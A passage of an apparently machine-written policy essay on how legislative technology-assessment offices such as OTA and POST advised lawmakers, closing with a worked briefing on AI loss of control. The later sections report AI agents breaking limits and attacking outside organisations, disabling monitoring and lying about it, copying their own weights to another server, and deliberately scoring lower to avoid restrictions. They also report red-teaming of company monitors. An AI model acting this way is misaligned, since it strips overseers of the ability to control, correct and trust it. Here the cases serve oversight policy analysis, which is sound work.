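This is a problem for anyone advising on speculative catastrophic risks, because an office that tells MPs only that experts disagree gives them a kind of evidence few of them use. The sample was only twelve MPs, but the interview findings were similar, and one MP trusted numbers "more than opinions". This is another reason to report a range of estimated probabilities and explain where they came from, since members who like numbers may trust a rough guess too much.

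Kenny and colleagues also asked how research reached people in Parliament. Most officials looked for it themselves, but 11 of 18 MPs said it mainly came to them unsolicited. Charities were especially good at sending it, and one peer praised them for understanding "the timing and the scheduling" of Parliament's work. An MP is therefore more likely to hear about a remote danger if somebody sends a short document just before a debate, and a campaign group is freer to do that than an impartial office.

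The survey questions were about research in general, and the four case studies concerned local government, the built environment, small businesses and national insurance, so they can't show whether members treat a warning about an unprecedented disaster like other research. Members might ignore such a warning because it seems remote or remember it because it is frightening. Rose, Kenny and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the use of evidence in legislatures*, noted that few scholars of evidence and policy had studied legislatures, so it isn't surprising that this narrower question is still open.

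### How OTA was useful to Congress

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber traced OTA's dealings with Congress and compared it with the three support agencies that outlasted it: the Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service and GAO. He theorizes that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. OTA served many committees and both parties, any of which could turn against it, so neutrality was the safest policy.

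Bimber wrote that OTA "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way" but helped committees to "frame issues and construct the policy agenda". The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, which quotes this passage, adds that in surveys most congressional staff called OTA's reports useful. OTA also wrote one-page summaries for members, and one representative asked whether these could be double-spaced. The article says that the number of people who read the reports is probably unknowable.

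In TAMI's terms, Bimber found that OTA affected knowledge and attitudes but led to little visible action. His theory also suggests why OTA might hesitate to give a firm opinion on a speculative catastrophe. A neutral office has little to gain from a judgment that nobody can check and that one party may resent. But honesty about uncertainty would produce the same cautious wording, so it is hard to tell which motive was at work.

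The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, later interviewed and surveyed current and former congressional staff, scientists, activists and lobbyists. It concluded in a 2019 report that the core problem was that Congress receives more information than it can absorb. If that's right, another report on an extreme risk may achieve little unless someone on a committee's staff has the time and training to use it.

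### Citations, requests and downloads

Usage records seem more objective than surveys, and they sometimes do point to real influence. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA about lie detectors. OTA reviewed the published studies and found no scientific validity in using lie detectors to screen staff. Five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of the devices, based "in no small part" on OTA's findings, according to The New Atlantis. The Supreme Court has also cited OTA's review.

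The New Atlantis also matches OTA reports with laws on workers who lost their jobs, the trucking industry, defence spending after the Cold War and preventive health care, all of which concerned things that were already happening. For lie detectors, OTA could review a body of experiments and Congress could restrict a particular practice, but with a speculative catastrophe there are usually no such experiments to review and no particular practice to restrict.

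Citation counts miss influence that happens in private. OTA's staff commented on draft bills and briefed congressional staff in person, work that may have left no public record. Citations can also name the wrong source. A British science minister, for example, credited another office with a report that was almost certainly POST's. A report may also persuade lawmakers not to act, which one former OTA employee thought was sometimes the best result of the office's work, but members rarely cite a report to explain why they didn't write a bill.

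Citation counts also include research used for show or political advantage. People told Kenny and colleagues that they used research to inform scrutiny and fill in background, but also to support views they already held, make an MP look well informed and score political points. Any of these uses can produce a citation. Suppose 100 people use a report that helps one party and 20 of them cite it, while 300 use a technical report and six cite it. The first report gets more than three times as many citations, although only a third as many people used it. OTA's studies of missile defence would score well on this measure, because they gave Democrats arguments for cutting the programme.

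A request for a report mostly shows what worried someone before the report existed. For example, the question that prompted the House of Lords Library's briefing on loss of control is evidence of one peer's concern, not of the briefing's effect. Download figures count a student the same as a minister, and they would probably rise after any well-publicised AI accident, regardless of the document's quality.

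Early usage counts are particularly unreliable for reports about rare disasters. After someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members "scrounged up" OTA's old reports on weapons of mass destruction, a former employee told The New Atlantis. OTA had published them in 1993 and closed two years later, so a count covering only their first few years would have missed this use. People may often leave such reports unused until something similar happens. The reports can still help then if the first event is small, as the anthrax attacks were compared with an epidemic, but not if the first event is the catastrophe itself.

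### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. OTA cost about $20 million a year, roughly 1% of the congressional budget. Closing it would save little, but abolishing a whole agency would show that the new majority was serious about cuts. OTA was also easy to abolish because it worked mainly for committee chairs, and many of the newly elected members hardly knew it existed.

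Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, argued that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies, though he also said it had "done a good job". Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, thought its reports came too late to affect decisions. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted members to talk directly to scientists.

OTA had defenders in both parties. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, argued that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the other support agencies were likely to face cuts or extra work. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. His colleague Henry Hyde said the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought a merger would harm the Research Service, and no version of it became law. OTA closed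 on 29 September 1995.

Many Republicans also thought OTA was too liberal, although they rarely said so in public. In 1977 a Republican left its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". In 1993 its longest-serving director, John Gibbons, became President Clinton's science adviser. Some former employees told The New Atlantis that 80 to 90% of the staff were Democrats. Carefully balanced reports might not have overcome that impression.

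### Whether warnings of disaster played a part

If work on a catastrophic risk contributed to OTA's closure, the most likely example is its work on missile defence. In a 1988 study, OTA warned that the software might fail catastrophically in a real war. The dispute had begun in 1984, when a physicist working under contract, without the usual advisory panel, concluded in a background paper that the chance of a working defence was too remote to guide national policy. By 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted", and many Republicans still resented it in 1995.

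OTA's Republican critics were angry about its verdict on their president's most ambitious defence programme. They would probably have been just as angry if OTA had found that the missile shield would work but cost too much. Their resentment did no obvious damage at first. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA's inflation-adjusted budget peaked in 1992, four years after the last of the missile defence reports. The critics were able to act only after the majority in Congress changed. The missile defence reports probably left OTA with fewer Republicans willing to save it, but a small agency with few supporters might have lost its funding in 1995 anyway.

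The criticisms that the Congressional Research Service and The New Atlantis collected include nothing about OTA's work on engineered microbes or self-copying machines. Nobody had much reason to be offended by that work, because OTA had called a genetic catastrophe highly unlikely and the regulation of molecular machines premature. OTA never faced the much harder test of telling Congress that an industry's main product might cause an unprecedented disaster, so the lack of criticism does not show that an office can safely give such warnings.

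### What changed after 1995

The agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work were shrinking. GAO had kept a staff of at least 5,300 for 20 years but was down to 3,500. Its head, Charles Bowsher, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that taking on the extra responsibilities was "not too feasible". He said GAO lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports. At the Congressional Research Service, an employee who had worked for both agencies recalled that anything taking two weeks or so used to count as a major project.

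The National Academies did more for Congress at first, although one analysis found that Congress's use of them soon returned to its earlier level. Their committees usually have to reach a consensus. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, who later worked at the Academies, said that organisers sometimes chose panels to avoid conflicting views. This is a serious drawback for studying speculative catastrophic risks, because a minority's fear of disaster may be the main reason for a study. OTA could report such disagreements, as it did with those over the missile shield's software.

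GAO returned to the subject in 2001, when Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a pilot study. GAO chose to assess fingerprinting and similar methods of identifying people at the border, and consulted 35 outside experts. An external review found the assessment only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because GAO had so little experience of policy analysis. From 2002 to 2019, GAO published fewer than one technology assessment a year on average, while OTA in its mature years had published 20 to 30 reports a year. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science team of 49 people, with plans to expand it to as many as 140, about the size OTA had been.

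The closure looks like a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers remove something and show what it was doing. To estimate the effect properly, one would need a similar legislature that kept its office:

effect of closure = (change in Congress) − (change in the comparison legislature)

The second term removes whatever would have happened anyway, provided that both legislatures were already following the same trend. No other legislature is similar enough to Congress to make that a safe assumption. European parliaments kept their offices, but the governments they scrutinise mostly depend on parliamentary support, and European elections and committees work differently from American ones.

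It is also unclear what to measure. Counting laws that deal directly with speculative catastrophes would be misleading. Congress passed the obvious examples, the nanotechnology act of 2003 and the catastrophic risk act of 2022, after OTA had closed, but that is because gray goo and AI became more prominent later, not because OTA had been holding Congress back. A better measure might be how accurately members describe a technology in hearings, but someone would have to read transcripts from before and after 1995 and score them without knowing the date.

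Congress also changed in other ways, so if it handled a technology badly in 2005, the loss of OTA is only one possible reason. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) noted that since 1985 Congress had cut the staff of the Congressional Research Service by 29%, of GAO by 41%, of House committees by 50% and of Senate committees by 20%. In a study Congress requested, the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress elected in 1978 and the one elected in 2014. The election that led to OTA's closure also changed who was writing the laws.

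The closure is better evidence about how an office survives. OTA had good relations with committee chairs for years, but when power moved to party leaders and new members, few people thought they needed it. An office that any member can use, such as POST, may be less exposed to such a shift in power.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by providing money and appointing a board. It did something similar for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an advisory body on government procedure that also lost its funding in 1995 and returned in 2009. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, led most of the early efforts to reopen OTA. His 2001 bill had 87 co-sponsors, almost all Democrats. In 2004 the House rejected a plan to spend $30 million on a similar centre inside GAO. Holt argued at a hearing that Congress had plenty of information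 but could not judge how much of it was valid or useful (AIP, 2006).

Support for reviving OTA grew again in the late 2010s. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill that year to reopen the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around the effects of automation, also wanted OTA back.

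In October 2019, a National Academy of Public Administration panel instead recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and creating a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA, and one panel member, Michael McCord, questioned whether an agency that Congress had declined to revive for nearly 25 years would keep its support. The adviser's office would also watch for technologies that might cause trouble later. No agency had expressly claimed that job, which left nobody watching for OTA's protoassembler. Two other groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, doubted that GAO's culture would adapt to questions about values or the distant future.

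Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argued that Congress would let GAO's new team grow if it earned legislators' trust. That trust can be fragile. In June 2025, shortly after GAO found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money, a House spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half. Congress kept the funding roughly level in November. As with OTA, the threat followed a dispute with the president's party over a current issue and was unrelated to remote dangers.

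AI strengthens the case for revival, and the Congressional Research Service put it first in a list of technologies that could make such advice necessary. But the old act only partly suits AI. It allows OTA's board to demand witnesses and documents by majority vote, a power OTA apparently never used. A revived OTA could use this power to see a company's internal safety tests, which GAO could not see through a chatbot account. However, the act forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities. Congress did not have AI models running on rented computers in mind when it passed the act in 1972, so it would need to say whether the ban applies to them before asking a new OTA to run its own tests.

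## What this implies for advising legislatures on frontier AI

An office briefing legislators on frontier AI can reuse much of the older work. It can break a disaster into steps, as OTA did for recombinant DNA, and identify a development that should prompt lawmakers to revisit the issue, as OTA did for molecular machines. OTA's study of missile defence software is probably the closest precedent, because OTA had to judge a system that nobody could test under the conditions that mattered, and the Defense Department refused to release part of the evidence.

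The cases of engineered microbes and molecular machines are less useful guides to frontier AI. Biologists could test engineered microbes on animals and publish the results, and skeptics with a suitable laboratory could repeat the work. Nobody had built a molecular machine, so Congress lost little by waiting. But almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and companies release new models every few months. They also use their strongest models internally before outsiders see them, and keep much of the evidence private. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

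### Who informs legislatures now

The broadest account of extreme AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contribute, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The second edition came out in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter update on safeguards, came out between the two editions.

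The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood uncertain and the potential severity extreme. Some experts think such an outcome is implausible, because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. In their section on loss of control, they don't give a probability or the number of experts who hold each view.

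Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies some of the test results behind such reviews and helps run the report's secretariat. It depends partly on companies' cooperation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI names the British and American institutes among its outside testers and says such testers received early versions of its o3 model. AISI is also part of the government. When agents in an AISI test attacked real people and organisations in July 2026, AISI investigated and wrote the public account. The account was frank, but a parliament should not have to rely on a government body's description of its own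 mistake.

The newest sources are embedded assessors, outsiders who work within an AI company with access much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

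Longer arrangements followed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad it existed but agreed that it did not amount to employee-level access.

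### What a legislative office can add

Evaluators no longer need a technology assessment office to reach legislators. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident. In March 2025 METR had also urged the US government to prepare rules on outside oversight, stronger security and the reporting of large training runs, and to measure how far companies had automated AI research.

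A legislative office can still offer help that none of these sources provides. Unlike AISI, it doesn't answer to ministers, and unlike METR, it doesn't need a company's permission to keep working. It knows which committee has a bill coming up, and members of every party can ask it basic questions in private. It can also turn a technical finding into options for law and explain the drawbacks of each. Evaluators are less well placed to do this because they stand to gain from laws that require more evaluation.

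The office has to work on a schedule that keeps up with new model releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of new OpenAI models published on four dates between late February and mid-November 2025, or about every 88 days. At that rate, there would be six to eight releases during an OTA study of 18 to 24 months, four between yearly reports, and one during a 13-week POST fellowship. The real numbers are higher because METR did not evaluate every model and OpenAI is only one company.

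Careful work therefore goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues stated that AI lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but they used evidence from before December 2025 and so could not account for the incidents of summer 2026. Most of a briefing doesn't depend on the latest model, though. The definition of the harm, the steps that lead to it and the legal options could stay current for years, while the record of test results might stay current for only a few months. An office could put a date on that record and update it each quarter, which is how often Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to publish.

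### A worked briefing on loss of control

Suppose a committee asks its office for four pages on loss of control. People use the phrase for many different events, so the office should begin by choosing one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A definition using both might read:

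> AI agents inside a company begin running without human knowledge or permission, continue for at least 30 days after people try to stop them, and cause at least 100 deaths or £1 billion of damage.

The figures are arbitrary, but witnesses would be discussing the same event. METR calls the first part, agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, a "rogue deployment". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

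**The steps.** The office could then list what has to happen and what people have observed so far:

| Step | Observed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent breaks its limits to pursue a goal | Yes, in tests that reached real systems | The AISI and Hugging Face incidents of 2026 |
| 2. It hides this from the people in charge | Partly | Models have switched off simulated monitoring and lied about it; in the 2026 incidents agents tried to hide their actions, but people found out |
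| 3. It obtains computing power and runs there without permission | Partly, in laboratories | One model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights to a new server; models tested in 2025 could not reliably pass identity checks |
| 4. It keeps running for 30 days after people try to stop it | No | METR thought agents of early 2026 lacked the means |
| 5. It causes 100 deaths or £1 billion of damage | No | No known case |

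Readers should not judge how close the disaster is by counting the steps already observed, because step 4 may be far harder than the others, or a company that depends on its agents may make it easier by hesitating to switch them off. The briefing should also state the conditions of each test. For example, the models that switched off monitoring had instructions to achieve their goal "at all costs". Reassuring results need the same care, because models now often recognise tests, and some have scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

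If one witness puts the chance of this event by 2030 at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10, the ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two chances multiplied together, is about 0.3%, and neither witness believes either number. The office should print both witnesses' estimates, with their names, and identify the step at which they disagree. If the sceptic is relying on monitoring at step 2, the committee can ask about METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which revealed new weaknesses in the monitoring within three weeks.

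**The burden of proof.** In a country with no law on how companies use AI internally, anyone who wants a limit has to show that there is a danger, and the company doesn't have to show anything. Members may not realise this, so the briefing should say it outright. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) would shift the burden to developers. To continue safely, they would have to be confident of four things:

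- training did not reward the model for subverting their control;
- strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
- it never attempted this while in use inside the company;
- they would detect it if the model reasoned about doing so.

These claims require evidence but not proof that nothing can go wrong, much like the standard of "no significant risk" that NIH applied to recombinant DNA. The legislature would still have to choose who bears the burden of proof. One compromise is to shift it to the developer once a review trigger is met.

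**The review trigger.** *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things that a threshold could measure. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's capabilities are a better guide but have to be tested. The risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is what people care about most, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. The paper recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

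Following that advice, independent testers could run a developer's strongest internal agent 60 times on a sealed network. Each time, the agent would try to copy itself to a computer it has no permission to use and keep running for an hour after an operator tries to stop it. If it succeeded even once, the testers would have to tell the office, and a named committee would have to hold a review within 30 days. If the agent's true success rate were 5%, 60 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. With only ten attempts, the testers would probably see none.

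The committee should add a second trigger for real incidents in which an agent acts against an outside organisation without permission. The incidents of summer 2026 would already have met it.

**The options.** The list should include one for members who think that existing precautions are enough:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A. Leave outside assessment voluntary | Already under way at two leading companies; easy to change as methods improve | A company can narrow the access or end it, and others need not join |
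| B. Require reports of serious incidents, and give independent assessors a legal right of access | Covers unreleased models; useful however likely the disaster is | Few qualified assessors; trade secrets could leak; companies may look less hard for incidents they must report |
| C. Once a trigger is met, require a regulator's approval before the company uses or trains stronger agents | Acts before the harm; makes the developer produce the evidence | A false alarm could halt useful work; regulators may lack the skill to judge; work could move abroad |

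Some existing rules go part of the way towards Option B. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements, and that the EU's code for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluators. They add that banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on site. Incident reporting is less developed. The World Internet Conference group found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

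OTA would have presented the table and stopped there. The office could help members further, without recommending anything, by explaining what someone would have to believe to prefer each option. Option A suits a member who trusts the companies to keep cooperating when the findings embarrass them. Option B suits a member who doesn't know how large the risk is and wants to find out. Option C suits a member who thinks step 4 could become possible before a legislature had time to respond, and that the harm would then be too large or too hard to reverse.

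### Objections to the briefing

Some readers will object that 60 attempts, 30 days and £1 billion make guesswork look scientific. American aviation rules can set a limit of one failure that prevents a safe landing per billion flight-hours because engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and even recent progress is hard to measure. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on analytical choices.

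The numbers in the briefing only define an event and a test. They may be badly chosen, but they are not estimates of how likely the event is. Any probabilities come from named witnesses. If a company offers a very small one, the office can ask how likely the company's argument is to be wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommended.

Legislators can also say how much risk they would accept, even before anyone can measure that risk well. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits for AI. A legislature could set the limits itself or tell a regulator to set them, and testers could use the limits to decide how sensitive the trigger should be.

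A more serious worry is that people will notice a trigger too late. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

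Legislation would add a longer delay. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in the 18 months a law might take to pass, or about 35-fold if the doubling time were half as long. The trigger should therefore be well below the level at which anyone expects danger, even though this will cause some false alarms. Lawmakers could also pass Option C in advance and have it apply only once the trigger is met. Since a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose, the committee should hold a review every six months even if the trigger has not been met.

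Another danger is that companies will shape the evidence they supply. METR has disclosed that in its study of four companies, it let each of them withdraw silently partway through, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It took no payment for its later study of Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that might help competitors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, but a parliament might vote in the meantime without knowing about the problem.

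An office can reduce this problem by printing the terms of access beside each finding. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Apollo got OpenAI's permission to explain the limits of its work in public. A committee with the power to demand documents could read the redacted parts in a closed session. It should also hear from critics who don't need any company's goodwill. Even with these measures, companies would control what assessors see unless the law gave assessors a right of access. The office should tell members that this argument for Option B comes largely from people who do assessments for a living.

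Finally, four pages about rogue agents may distract members from people whom AI is already harming. The World Internet Conference group considered crime, false information and failures in critical systems most pressing because they have already done damage. But it also wanted capability thresholds set in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. Option B would help with some ordinary problems, since a duty to report serious incidents would cover an agent that wiped a hospital's records, but Option C would not help a pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. If there is time for only one AI bill, a member could reasonably prefer one about fraud, and the briefing should make that trade-off clear.
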